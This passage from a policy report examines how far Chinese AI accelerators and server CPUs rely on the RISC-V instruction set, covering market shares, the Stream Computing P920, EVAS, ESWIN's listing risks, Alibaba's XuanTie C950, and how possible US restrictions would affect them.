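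The phrase suggests that Alibaba designed the arithmetic hardware itself, but it doesn't specify the instruction set. A company can build its own parallel processor around RISC-V control cores, as Tenstorrent did, and call the result self-developed. T-Head also designs RISC-V CPUs under the XuanTie name, so it would have good control cores available. Alibaba is the most likely of the four largest makers to have RISC-V somewhere in its accelerators, but this is an inference from its other products, and TrendForce does not report it.

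Even less is public about the Kunlun chips from Baidu's unit Kunlunxin. The most useful evidence comes from a competitor. Enflame, a Shanghai chip company that applied to list on the city's stock exchange, had to answer the exchange's questions about its market and technology. In Enflame's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告*, its written reply from 2026, it sorts the main accelerators sold in China into two groups:

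- General-purpose GPUs combine units for general parallel computing with units for AI. Enflame puts Nvidia, Hygon, T-Head, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar in this group.
- Domain-specific chips put more of their area into AI arithmetic and less into general computing. Enflame puts Huawei, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and itself in this group.

The sorting gives some indication of how the arithmetic hardware works, but it doesn't show which instruction set any of these chips use, because designers can use RISC-V or avoid it in either type. Enflame points out that the two types are converging, since Nvidia has added dedicated matrix hardware to its GPUs and Enflame is adding GPU-style threads to its chips.

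### Enflame and the GPU makers

Enflame's chips contain programmable processors, 24 in the current generation, that run an instruction set the company owns outright. To simplify programming, the latest version of the instruction set has single instructions that fetch or multiply a whole matrix. Like Huawei and Cambricon, Enflame supplies a compiler for its own instructions.

Public evidence about the GPU makers' chips mostly concerns software. Moore Threads and MetaX advertise that their chips are compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, but this does not show which instruction set the chips use. Developers can keep most of their CUDA source code because the maker's compiler translates it into whatever instructions the chip uses.

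Customers rarely have to deal with an accelerator's instruction set. Moore Threads estimates that moving a CUDA application of medium complexity to its chips takes one person-day, according to a comparison by Enflame. Enflame gives the same figure for its own chips, which take a different approach from Nvidia's. These estimates may be low because both companies want to win Nvidia's customers, and a large application could take far longer. But if the figures are even roughly right, most customers would not notice whether an accelerator used RISC-V or a private instruction set.

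TrendForce's *China’s GPU Vendors Roll Out New Architectures and Products* (2026) describes products from Iluvatar and MetaX. Iluvatar's TY1100, a small module for robots and similar devices, combines the company's own GPU with a 12-core Arm v9 CPU. It is not a data-centre accelerator, so it shows only that Iluvatar chose Arm when it needed a CPU beside its GPU. MetaX's X206, a new GPU for scientific computing, runs on the company's own software stack. The article doesn't give the instruction set of either company's GPU.

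### Documented and undocumented shares

The table combines this evidence with Morgan Stanley's projected shares. "Undocumented" means that Enflame's filing, the makers' documents discussed above and the trade press do not establish which instruction set a chip uses. Other manuals or listing documents from some makers may identify it.

| Maker | Projected share, 2026 | Instruction set for arithmetic | Control core | On-chip CPU |
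|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | 62% | Huawei's own | Scalar units with Huawei's own instructions | Arm: TaiShan in the first 910, Linx816 in the 950 |
| Cambricon | 14% | MLU, its own | Undocumented as a separate core; its published instruction set includes control | Undocumented |
| Alibaba (Zhenwu) | about 5% | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Baidu (Kunlun) | about 5% | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
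| Enflame | part of the remaining 14% | Enflame's own | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Iluvatar | part of the remaining 14% | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented in its data-centre GPUs; Arm in the TY1100 |
| Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Hygon | part of the remaining 14% | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

Huawei and Cambricon, which together account for 76% of the projected market, do not need RISC-V for their accelerators' main computing. Enflame adds about 2% to 4%. It sold 66,000 accelerator cards in 2025, about 4% of the 1.64 million that Chinese makers supplied that year (about 41% of the roughly 4 million cards shipped in China). Its revenue suggests a share closer to 2%, because it was 990 million yuan, about 15% of Cambricon's, and Cambricon's market share is 14%. The share documented as not needing RISC-V for main computing is therefore between 78% and 80%, and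 the remaining 20% to 22% is unknown.

The Next Web doesn't specify whether Morgan Stanley's percentages are shares of chips or of revenue, and the difference could be large for Alibaba. T-Head announced in May 2026 that it had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips in total. A 5% share of a domestic market the size of 2025's would be only 82,000 cards a year, and at that rate T-Head would have needed almost seven years to reach its total. Its share by number of chips is therefore probably well above 5%.

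If Alibaba's true share were 15% and everyone else's shrank in proportion, Huawei and Cambricon would still have about 68% of the market together. The unknown share would rise to somewhat under a third.

The unknown share is an upper limit on how much of the market depends on RISC-V, and the true figure is probably well below it. The unknown share includes GPUs whose makers have built their own architectures and compilers. If any of these chips contain RISC-V cores, they may use them only to issue commands, as Tenstorrent's chips do.

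### RISC-V controllers that nobody has disclosed

Any of the chips in the table, including Huawei's, could contain small RISC-V management controllers like those in Nvidia's GPUs. A chip maker has little reason to mention such a controller in an annual report or a guide for programmers.

Huawei's 2019 slides include diagrams of the Ascend 310 and the larger Ascend 910. Both show a block labelled "TS", apparently the task scheduler. In the 310, this block is an Arm A55 core, but the 910 diagram doesn't identify the processor inside. The 310 also has an Arm Cortex-M3, which suggests that Huawei preferred Arm for small controllers at the time. RISC-V has spread a great deal since then, and Huawei may have switched to it.

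Financial filings are also of little help in identifying a chip's instruction set. Enflame told the exchange that it spent 33 million yuan in 2024 on licensing chip designs from a company it calls only "supplier N". It described the designs as standard interfaces and said it ended up not using them. The purchase of a RISC-V controller could look much the same in a chip maker's accounts.

A chip with a hidden controller of this kind would rank only at the management level of the scale. A restriction could still create some engineering work for the chip's maker, particularly if the maker had licensed the controller from an American company and relied on that company for updates.

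## Chinese accelerators built on RISC-V

Some smaller Chinese companies advertise RISC-V as the basis of their AI chips, so a restriction would affect them more directly than Huawei or Cambricon. One of them, EVAS Intelligence, has a RISC-V accelerator in volume production. Most of the others make chips for consumer devices, cars or server management. Together these companies probably supply about 1% of China's data-centre accelerators.

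The P920 has the fullest public description of any of these chips. The Chinese company Stream Computing presented it in 2021 as an accelerator for running trained models in data centres. The company built its own arithmetic hardware around a RISC-V core from one Taiwanese company, and another Taiwanese company manufactured the chip.

### How the P920 runs a program

The P920 has 32 identical cores, according to RISC-V International's *NeuralScale* (2021), a blog post in which Stream Computing describes the design. Each core pairs a small RISC-V processor, the scalar core, with a much larger neural core that does the arithmetic. Both work from a single stream of instructions:

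1. The scalar core fetches and decodes every instruction.
2. It executes the ordinary RISC-V instructions itself, one after another.
3. It passes vector and matrix instructions to the neural core, which breaks them into simpler operations.
4. An issue unit sorts these operations into three buffers, one for the vector unit, one for the matrix engine and one for the circuit that moves data.
5. The issue unit starts operations in order, up to three at once. It holds an operation back if its memory addresses overlap with those of an operation that is still running.
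6. The results go into vector registers or into small memories beside the arithmetic units.

On Huawei's DaVinci core, a program has to set flags to make a multiplication wait for its data. The P920 does this in hardware by checking addresses, which should make it easier to program.

Each matrix engine has 64 × 32, or 2,048, multipliers, and each multiplier can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 1 GHz, the 32 engines together manage about 131 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Stream Computing rates the chip at 128 trillion, apparently because it counts in multiples of 1,024. With 8-bit numbers the rating doubles to 256 trillion. If the scalar core completes one operation per cycle, its share of one core's capacity is

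1 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.0002, or about 0.02%.

The P920's total processing performance, the metric used in US export controls, is 128 × 16 = 2,048, about 13% of an H100's. It draws 130 watts and uses ordinary DDR memory instead of HBM.

### More than 50 custom instructions

Stream Computing used draft version 0.8 of the RISC-V vector extension and added more than 50 of its own instructions in custom-3, one of the opcode families open to private instructions. It kept the register fields in their standard positions so that the scalar core could decode standard and custom instructions in much the same way.

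A 32-bit instruction has no room for the height and width of a matrix, so Stream Computing added 22 control registers to hold such settings. For example, to add the same row of numbers to every row of a matrix, a program first uses standard RISC-V instructions to write the matrix's dimensions into the control registers and the two memory addresses into ordinary registers. It then issues one custom instruction, in which one field selects addition and another specifies adding a row rather than a column.

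The P920 is among the accelerators most dependent on RISC-V, because its control, vector and matrix instructions all belong to one RISC-V program. Tenstorrent's matrix engine, by contrast, accepts commands from any processor that can write to memory. Stream Computing would have had to change the P920's instruction encoding, decoder and compiler to move it to another instruction set. It could have kept the multipliers, which provide nearly all the performance and probably took more work to design than the parts it would have changed.

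### Where the P920's parts came from

| Input | Source | US measure that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Base instructions, draft vector extension, room for custom instructions | The open RISC-V standard | A ban on standards work, but only for later versions |
| Scalar core: the N25F, a 32-bit design with 64 KB caches for instructions and data | Andes, Taiwan | A licence rule on core designs, if it covered foreign suppliers |
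| Neural core, custom instructions and control registers | Stream Computing | None directly |
| Compiler and runtime software | Stream Computing, building on TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks | Limits on toolchain support, although TVM is public code |
| Manufacturing on a 12-nanometre process | TSMC, Taiwan | A foundry rule |

No American company appears in the table. US companies may still have contributed, since they supply much of the world's chip design software and many of the ready-made circuits for memory and PCIe connections. The blog post doesn't name Stream Computing's suppliers of design software or ready-made circuits.

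A rule that stopped TSMC from making the P920 would have done the most damage. The N25F is a fairly ordinary small processor, and Stream Computing could have licensed a similar one elsewhere or designed its own with some delay. But it could not itself have manufactured a 400-square-millimetre chip with 12-nanometre transistors, and few foundries can. Existing controls restrict this kind of work, and the presumption foundries must apply to chips from unapproved designers probably covers a chip like the P920.

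A ban on American standards work would have made little difference to the P920, because anyone could already download the draft vector extension and Stream Computing used it without waiting for the final version. However, public compilers now target the ratified extension, so the vector code they produce may not run on a chip that follows the draft.

### What became of the P920

According to a July 2021 RISC-V International blog post, Stream Computing was about to start mass production. The company planned to release about 30 neural networks tuned for the chip and to improve the design for its next generation.

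Stream Computing ran its own tests of the P920 on ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, and BERT, an early language model. The P920 beat two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the V100, on speed, delay and energy efficiency. Compared with Goya, an accelerator from Habana, it was about equally fast and 1.5 times as energy efficient on ResNet-50, and 2.37 times as fast and 3.56 times as energy efficient on BERT. The two GPUs were several years old by then, and Nvidia had released the much faster A100 in 2020.

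It is unclear how many P920s Stream Computing sold. In 2026, Enflame gave the Shanghai exchange a list of the main accelerators sold in China, and it includes neither the company nor the chip. The P920 would also suit today's large language models poorly, because generating each token requires reading most or all of a model's active weights from memory, and the chip's four DDR interfaces are far slower than HBM. RISC-V did not cause this weakness, since a chip with another instruction set and the same memory would have it too.

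### EVAS Intelligence and the Epoch chip

EVAS Intelligence (奕行智能) is the most important of these companies. It started in February 2022 to make chips for self-driving cars, and it brought several car chips into production. By September 2026 it was mass-producing Epoch, its RISC-V AI chip, according to Caixin's *芯片企业奕行智能完成20亿元融资 投后估值近150亿元* (2026).

According to GMT8 Press' *YiXing Intelligence completed a 1.5 billion yuan Series B financing* (2026), EVAS announced the round in April 2026. Four Beijing industrial investment funds led it jointly. EVAS planned to spend most of the money on producing and selling Epoch chips, developing a new flagship, building up its software and expanding abroad. Caixin reported in September that the company had raised 2 billion yuan at a valuation of nearly 15 billion. If these were separate rounds, EVAS raised 3.5 billion yuan within a year, about three and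 a half times Enflame's 2025 revenue.

EVAS also wants to sell whole systems. 云鹏's *刚刚，业界首个RISC-V AI算力超节点方案，首秀WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that EVAS exhibited a RISC-V "supernode", the usual Chinese name for a large scale-up domain, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. EVAS has also agreed with 中能智算 and 国富数据 to build a data centre that produces model output for sale, which 证券时报's *奕行智能携手中能智算、国富数据共建全球首套全栈RISC-V超节点AI Token工厂* calls a "token factory". These plans show that EVAS is aiming at the same customers as Huawei, but a trade-fair exhibit and a partnership are weak evidence of sales.

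Volume production puts EVAS ahead of a company with only a prototype. Its exposure to a restriction is harder to judge, since GMT8 Press doesn't give Epoch's performance, memory, manufacturing process or foundry, or the supplier of its RISC-V cores. The core supplier matters a great deal here:

- If EVAS designed the cores itself, a licence rule on US core designs would not touch them.
- If it licensed them from Andes, as Stream Computing did, the effect would depend on whether the United States extended the rule to Taiwanese companies.
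- If it licensed them from SiFive or another American company, it could lose support and access to newer designs, though it would still have the files it had already received.

In all three cases EVAS would still need a foundry, and the foundry would be subject to the existing controls.

### Edge chips, management chips and CPUs

Many other Chinese chips combine RISC-V with AI, but they do different jobs from a data-centre accelerator. Edge chips run small models in devices such as cameras, cars and robots, where low cost and low power use matter more than speed.

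SpacemiT, a company in Hangzhou, makes the K1, an eight-core processor for single-board computers and laptops. SpacemiT designed the cores itself and rates the chip's AI performance at about 2 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the P920's rating for 8-bit numbers.

ESWIN Computing in Beijing makes chips for screens, cars and robots. Its website, *A RISC-V Oriented Chip Product Provider*, divides the company's products into chips for "smart devices", which mostly handle displays and video, and chips for "embodied intelligence". One of its edge AI chips, the EIC7700X, uses P550 cores designed by SiFive, an American company.

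Lion Rock, which StarFive (2025) launched in Hong Kong, is a RISC-V data-centre management chip, a type that monitors a server and lets operators control it remotely. StarFive had begun trial production and received its first orders by November 2025, and it planned full production for early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Hong Kong Reportedly Joins Silicon Race with RISC-V Data Center Chip* (2025). The chip's intended uses include AI servers, so a server full of Huawei accelerators could contain a RISC-V management chip that does none of the AI computing.

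Zhihe Computing's Archimedes CPUs are closer to accelerators, since they combine general computing with AI inference (running trained models). GMT8 Press' *Knowledge-based calculation integration release and promotion of a unified CPU product* (2025) reports that they are for servers from the edge to the cloud. They still belong with the other RISC-V server CPUs, which have different limits from accelerators.

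| Chip | Main use | Source of RISC-V cores | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Computing P920 | Data-centre accelerator | Andes | About to enter mass production in July 2021; later sales unclear |
| EVAS Epoch | Data-centre accelerator | Unclear | In volume production by September 2026 |
| SpacemiT K1 | Small computers | SpacemiT | On sale |
| ESWIN EIC7700X | Edge AI | SiFive | On sale |
| StarFive Lion Rock | Server management | Unclear | Trial production in November 2025 |
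| Zhihe Archimedes | Server CPU with AI inference | Apparently Zhihe | Announced in July 2025 |

A restriction on RISC-V could affect every company in this table, but only the first two rows list data-centre accelerators. A broad rule would therefore mostly affect products that have little to do with the purpose of the US controls on AI chips.

### What ESWIN tells investors

ESWIN Computing, founded by Wang Dongsheng, a former chairman of the display-panel maker BOE, began trading in Hong Kong on October 9, 2026. TechNode's *RISC-V chipmaker ESWIN Computing lists in Hong Kong* (2026) describes the company as expanding from display chips into car electronics, robotics and AI computing. ESWIN had to disclose the risks to its business in order to list, and its case is informative because its strategy is closely tied to RISC-V. Its 2025 draft listing document reported more than 20 series of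 RISC-V cores and a seat on the board of RISC-V International.

RISC-V is still a small part of ESWIN Computing's sales. In the January 2026 draft of its listing document, ESWIN cites estimates it commissioned from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which put its 2024 revenue from chips with RISC-V as the main processor at 161 million yuan. That was roughly 8% of its total revenue of about 2 billion yuan that year.

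The first risk in the January draft is that ESWIN depends on a few customers, the largest of which provided 67% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The draft then describes a commercial risk of using RISC-V. Customers may be slow to switch to it, or may not switch at all, because the x86 and Arm instruction sets have been around longer and have more software and developers.

ESWIN does not list losing access to the RISC-V standard among the risks to its business and industry. Its closest warning is about open-source software and technology in general. Some licences could force the company to publish its own code, and developers may stop maintaining open-source projects. ESWIN also warns that new trade restrictions could cut it off from essential technology, equipment or components. These presumably include foreign core designs, though ESWIN doesn't mention them specifically.

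ESWIN has no factory of its own and used eight manufacturers in the first nine months of 2025, some in China and some abroad. Another 23 companies assembled, packaged and tested its products. It worked mainly with six large suppliers of electronic design automation software. Its five largest suppliers accounted for 56.2% of its purchases. ESWIN warns that export controls could stop any of these partners from meeting their obligations, and that bringing in a new manufacturer would take a long time.

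ESWIN's description of its American ties is fairly reassuring by comparison. It uses some US-origin items but can usually receive them without a licence. Its imports from the United States are all intellectual property or services, in very small amounts, and may include the RISC-V cores it licensed from SiFive. Most of its manufacturers and packaging companies are in China, and as far as ESWIN knows, foreign restrictions do not affect their operations.

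Since January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and required investors to report some deals. ESWIN's lawyers advised that the company may fall under this rule, although an exemption for publicly traded shares could cover buyers in the offering. The rule depends on the kind of technology a company develops, so switching from RISC-V to Arm would not help ESWIN avoid it.

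Companies have a legal incentive to list many risks in such documents, because investors may sue over those they leave out. ESWIN listed sandstorms and unregistered office leases but not the loss of the RISC-V standard, which suggests that its lawyers thought this unlikely or not very damaging. This evidence is limited, because risk sections contain a lot of standard wording and ESWIN wanted investors to like RISC-V. Its business also differs from EVAS's, since display chips need neither HBM nor the most advanced manufacturing.

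### Their share of China's accelerators

EVAS's sales are the main unknown. A 1% share of the cards that Chinese makers supplied in 2025 would have been about 16,000.

ESWIN Computing's market data give a rough upper limit for 2024. The five largest Chinese suppliers of chips with RISC-V as the main processor were ESWIN and four companies that mainly sell chips for wireless audio, connected devices, video and consumer electronics. The fifth-largest had revenue of 130 million yuan from these chips that year. Any other Chinese company, including EVAS, must have had less, provided that Frost & Sullivan counted accelerators in this market. Enflame's sales in 2025 averaged about 15,000 yuan per card. At that price, 130 million yuan would buy fewer than 9,000 cards, or about 0.5% of the 2025 total.

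EVAS has probably grown since then, because it has moved Epoch into volume production and raised a lot of money. But it is unlikely to have overtaken Enflame already, which had a 2% to 4% share in 2025 and did not list EVAS among the main accelerators. About 1% therefore seems a reasonable guess for the combined share of all the openly RISC-V accelerators, and more than 4% seems unlikely. Their share of total computing power could be higher or lower, depending on how fast Epoch is compared with Huawei's chips.

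EVAS's share could rise quickly. If it spent 2 billion yuan entirely on cards that cost it 15,000 yuan each, it could pay for about 133,000, equal to 8% of Chinese output in 2025. But some of its money has to go to paying engineers and developing the next chip, and it would have to find a foundry and memory suppliers able to deliver that many.

Alibaba could change the estimate more than any of these companies. If its Zhenwu accelerators turn out to contain RISC-V cores, the estimated share of Chinese accelerators with such cores would rise by at least 5 percentage points.

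## Host processors and AI work on CPUs

The instruction set matters most in an AI server's host CPU, because this processor has to run existing operating systems and applications. Even so, losing RISC-V would probably not leave Chinese AI servers short of host CPUs in the next few years. China's established server CPUs use other instruction sets, mainly Arm and x86 (the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors). The first RISC-V core that could plausibly compete with them appeared only in March 2026.

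### What the host does, and why agents need more of it

When a user sends a question to a language model, the host CPU receives it over the network and converts the text into the numbers the model works with. It groups the question with other users' requests, launches programs on the accelerators, and converts the result back into text. If the host is slow at any of this, expensive accelerators sit idle.

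Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, give the CPU more work. When an agent fixes a bug, the accelerators generate a few lines of code, and then a CPU compiles the program, runs the tests and returns the errors to the model, perhaps dozens of times. Compilers, web browsers and databases are full of branches and single-number calculations, which matrix engines can't handle.

Arm told investors in May 2026 that CPU requirements grow at least fourfold as workloads become more agent-driven. The exact multiple deserves some caution because Arm earns its money from CPUs. The claim that demand is rising is more credible, because Nvidia, which makes most of its money from accelerators, has announced a rack of 256 Arm-based CPUs, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

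### Software written for other processors

An accelerator's customers rarely deal with its instruction set, but a host CPU runs thousands of programs from many suppliers, some of whom deliver only compiled files. If a bank's database exists only for x86, the bank can't move it to a RISC-V server until the supplier recompiles and retests it. The driver that lets the operating system control the accelerator also has to exist for the host's instruction set.

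Open-source software is much easier to move. Venieri, Madella and colleagues ran the same version of Linux, compiler and mathematical library on RISC-V, Arm and x86 servers (*Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, 2026). RISC-V's optional extensions create a further difficulty, because two RISC-V processors may support different instructions. RISC-V International therefore publishes profiles, which list the extensions a general-purpose processor must have. A supplier can then compile a program once for all processors that meet a profile.

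### Kunpeng, Hygon and Loongson

Huawei designs its own Arm-compatible server CPUs, called Kunpeng. According to Data Center Dynamics, it chose Arm to avoid depending on the American companies Intel and AMD. TechRadar's *Huawei progetta una CPU da 256 core per sfidare AMD EPYC* reports that the Kunpeng 950 comes in 96-core and 192-core versions and that Huawei plans processors with up to 256 cores by 2028. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a cluster of these CPUs for databases, business applications and some AI inference. Huawei showed the cluster in Barcelona in March 2026, according to *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (Li, 2026).

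Hygon sells x86 server CPUs, which can run most existing server software unchanged. Its designs descend from AMD's first Zen processors, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. The US government put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019 and AMD stopped sharing newer designs, but Hygon continued to develop the ones it already had. If the US banned exports of its RISC-V cores, Chinese companies might similarly lose access to newer cores but continue to develop the ones they already had.

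Loongson has used its own instruction set, LoongArch, since 2021. No foreign company can withdraw it, but Loongson and its partners have to port software to it themselves. To reduce that work, Loongson added instructions that help its processors translate x86 and Arm programs as they run. Translation slows programs somewhat, so Loongson's CPUs best suit government and other customers who value independence above performance.

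### Arm's licences and Huawei's fallback

Chinese chip designers may be unable to license Arm's best cores. US and UK rules require Arm to get export licences for certain high-performance processors, and Arm says in its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) that these can be difficult to obtain. It licenses slower cores to Chinese customers instead, and reports no material loss of business so far.

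The limit applies to designs more than to finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China*, Arm can't license its Neoverse V3 core to Chinese CPU developers, but it can sell them the AGI CPU, a finished processor with 136 of those cores. A finished CPU transfers much less knowledge than a core design, and the supplier can stop deliveries at any time, whereas a licensee with a willing foundry can keep making chips from the design.

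ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, became a customer for the AGI CPU in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. In the article, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, argued that CPUs are harder to control than AI chips because Washington "would have to limit everything". Chinese buyers may still have to wait for deliveries, because in July Arm reported demand of more than $2 billion over two financial years but had secured manufacturing capacity for only $1 billion.

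Huawei suddenly lost Arm's support in May 2019, after the US government restricted its access to American technology. Arm told its staff to stop working with the company, according to a leaked memo described in *Arm Deals Massive Blow to Huawei* (Dahad, 2019). That August, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company's planned chips were safe because it held a perpetual licence to version 8 of the Arm architecture. He said Huawei could use RISC-V if Arm's newer technology became unavailable. China Daily's *Huawei mulls open-source chip design if US ban continues* quotes him as saying "The challenge is not insurmountable," and reports that Huawei still preferred Arm and had not begun moving to RISC-V.

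Seven years later, Huawei's server CPUs are still Arm-compatible, as are the CPU cores inside its Ascend 950 accelerator. RISC-V has therefore been a fallback for Huawei's CPUs. A restriction would make that fallback less useful but would not take away any processor that Huawei sells today.

RISC-V matters more to Chinese companies without such a licence. A firm that wants to design a fast server CPU can't get Neoverse V3 from Arm, and x86 licences are almost impossible to obtain. It could choose LoongArch, accept a slower Arm core, or build on RISC-V.

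### The SG2044, a RISC-V server CPU already on sale

Until recently, choosing RISC-V meant accepting a much slower server. Venieri and colleagues describe Sophgo's SG2044, which has 64 cores from Alibaba's XuanTie family, as the most powerful RISC-V processor on the market for scientific computing. On several workloads it was 8 to 15 times slower than two-processor systems using Intel's Xeon Platinum 8480+ and Nvidia's Grace, so the gap per processor is roughly half as large.

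RISC-V explains little of that gap:

| | SG2044 | Intel system | Nvidia Grace system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | x86 | Arm |
| Cores | 64 | 112 | 144 |
| Vector width per core, in bits | 128 | 2 × 512 | 4 × 128 |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 12 nm | Intel 7 | TSMC 4N |

In a test of dense matrix arithmetic, Venieri and colleagues found that a single core's speed roughly followed the width of its vector units. The RISC-V vector extension allows much wider units than the SG2044's, so Sophgo or a successor could build them without changing the instruction set. Manufacturing also puts RISC-V chips at a disadvantage. *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (2026), which tests a language for parallel programming, notes that two of its RISC-V machines were made with processes inferior even to those used for older x86 servers.

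Sophgo's main problem with US controls is also unrelated to its instruction set. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, after a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo was reportedly found in a Huawei accelerator.

### Alibaba's XuanTie C950

Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, unveiled the XuanTie C950 at a conference in Shanghai on March 24, 2026. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) describes it as a core design for other companies to build into their chips, though news reports often call it a chip. A cluster holds up to eight cores. To build a large server CPU, a chip maker has to join many clusters and add memory controllers and other connections.

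The core can decode eight instructions per cycle and runs at up to 3.2 GHz. It keeps more than 1,000 instructions in progress, so it can work on later ones while an earlier one waits for data. Alibaba reports a score of more than 70 on SPECint2006, an old but widely used test of single-core speed on ordinary programs. The score is a record for RISC-V and about three times that of Alibaba's earlier C920, the core family used in the SG2044.

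The result is respectable by international standards, but not remarkable. *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models* (Sharwood, 2026) cites an analysis that puts the C950 nearly level with Apple's M1, a laptop processor from 2020. The best evidence from outside Alibaba comes from Nick Brown, a University of Edinburgh researcher who was among the first people to try the core. *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片* (Li, 2026) reports that Brown, speaking at the Shanghai conference, called it the first RISC-V CPU comparable with mainstream server products. The article also reports Alibaba's claim of an advantage of more than 30% over some mainstream products in cloud networking and storage, but doesn't name those products.

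Two optional units do AI arithmetic. The vector unit follows the standard RISC-V vector extension, while the matrix engine is a separate co-processor with Alibaba's own instructions. Both use the same memory addresses as the CPU, so a program can pass a block of numbers to the matrix engine without first copying it to another chip, as a separate accelerator would require.

### Language models without a separate accelerator

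Alibaba says the C950 with these units can "smoothly" run Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V3, two models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Li's article doesn't give a speed in tokens per second, but the memory implies a rough upper limit.

Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the processor has to read about 22 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for one user. Dividing the memory bandwidth by 22 gigabytes gives the highest possible speed, however fast the arithmetic units are:

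| Memory system | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| SG2044, as measured by Venieri and colleagues | 107 | 5 |
| 12 channels of fast DDR5, as in Arm's AGI CPU | 845 | 38 |
| An accelerator at the threshold in the US licensing policy | 6,500 | 295 |

The SG2044 server in those tests had only 128 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model at this precision, so the first row shows the speed its memory would allow, not a practical setup. A C950 chip's speed could fall anywhere in the range of the first two rows, depending on the memory its maker gave it. At 38 tokens per second, one person could use the model comfortably. An accelerator's lead grows when many people use the model at once, because it can read each parameter once and apply it to dozens of requests. This takes a lot of arithmetic, which a large matrix engine can do.

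Venieri and colleagues tested CPUs on a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also uses only some of its parameters for each token. The SG2044 generated 17.4 tokens per second, compared with 14.0 on the Intel system, and produced more tokens per unit of energy than either of the other systems tested. The tests used no proprietary optimisations, so Intel's own software might well have put the Intel system ahead.

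GPUs have a clear advantage on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. AMD reports up to 51.8 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on a single workstation GPU. Even at half a byte per parameter, the SG2044 would have to read 13.5 gigabytes for each token, which would limit it to about 8 tokens per second. Part of AMD's lead comes from software that drafts several tokens ahead, a method the SG2044 could also use.

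CPUs with AI units can handle occasional requests and small models, and they can save the cost of an accelerator in a server that mostly does other work. They are a poor substitute for accelerators in a data centre that serves millions of users, and they cannot replace them for training large models.

### Who makes the 5-nanometre chip

Alibaba says it has verified the C950 on a 5-nanometre process but has not named the foundry. TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026) reports, citing sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, that it may be TSMC. The foundry could also differ between products, because each company that licenses the core will choose its own.

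If TSMC makes the chips, the existing foundry rule is the control that matters. For an unapproved designer, TSMC would have to overcome the presumption that the chips are restricted data-centre chips. An ordinary CPU probably falls far below the performance thresholds. The presumption would be harder to overcome for a chip with large matrix engines, the version Alibaba advertises for AI.

If a Chinese foundry makes the chips, the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can produce. In both cases a C950 chip faces the same obstacle as an Arm or LoongArch chip of similar size and speed. TrendForce also cites analysts who expect capacity constraints to keep Alibaba from scaling up production much.

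### The Xiangshan core

The Chinese Academy of Sciences develops another fast RISC-V core, Xiangshan, and publishes its source code for anyone to download and modify. At the Shanghai conference, Damo Academy agreed to develop the next generation with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software and the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. The partners also plan to work on the on-chip interconnect needed to combine dozens of cores into a server CPU, and on letting one core run several streams of instructions at once.

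A licence rule on American core designs would not cover Xiangshan, whose developers and source code are already in China. It would also have little effect on the C950, which Alibaba designed itself. Chinese companies that wanted a RISC-V server CPU would lose American help with standards and tools, but they would keep two of the most advanced RISC-V core designs available.

### Host CPUs without RISC-V

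If RISC-V disappeared entirely, Chinese AI servers could still use most of the CPUs they use now:

| Source of CPUs | Instruction set | Main foreign dependence | Effect of losing RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Kunpeng | Arm | Newer versions of Arm | Loses a fallback |
| Hygon | x86 | The original AMD licence | None |
| Loongson | LoongArch | None for the instruction set | None |
| Imported CPUs from Intel, AMD and Arm | x86 and Arm | Continued permission to export | None |
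| Sophgo, XuanTie C950, Xiangshan | RISC-V | Shared standards and tools | Loses its basis |

Only the last row would need a replacement. The SG2044 is too slow for most demanding servers, and the C950 and the next Xiangshan have yet to be produced in large numbers as server chips. A restriction would mainly affect future products, and companies that have neither Huawei's Arm licence nor their own CPU design.

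The number of CPUs China needs is a bigger problem than the choice of instruction set. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system has 192 Kunpeng CPUs for its 384 accelerators, or one for every two. At that ratio, the 1.64 million accelerator cards that Chinese makers supplied in 2025 would need about 820,000 host CPUs. If AI agents quadruple the requirement, as Arm expects, the same number of cards would need about 3.3 million.

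Advanced CPUs made in China compete with accelerators for scarce manufacturing capacity. Importing finished CPUs would free some of that capacity, but switching from Arm to RISC-V would not. RISC-V would become much more important to Chinese servers if the United States also cut off those imports.

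## Replacing or forking RISC-V

A Chinese company that uses RISC-V in its accelerator could respond to a US restriction in three ways. It could keep using the ratified specification, work with other companies on a separate Chinese version (a fork), or replace its RISC-V control cores with Arm-compatible or private ones. Even replacing the cores would leave the matrix engine, the memory system and the links between chips largely unchanged. Software is the harder problem for Chinese accelerators, and Huawei has struggled with it despite owning its instruction set.

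The best response depends on the form of the restriction:

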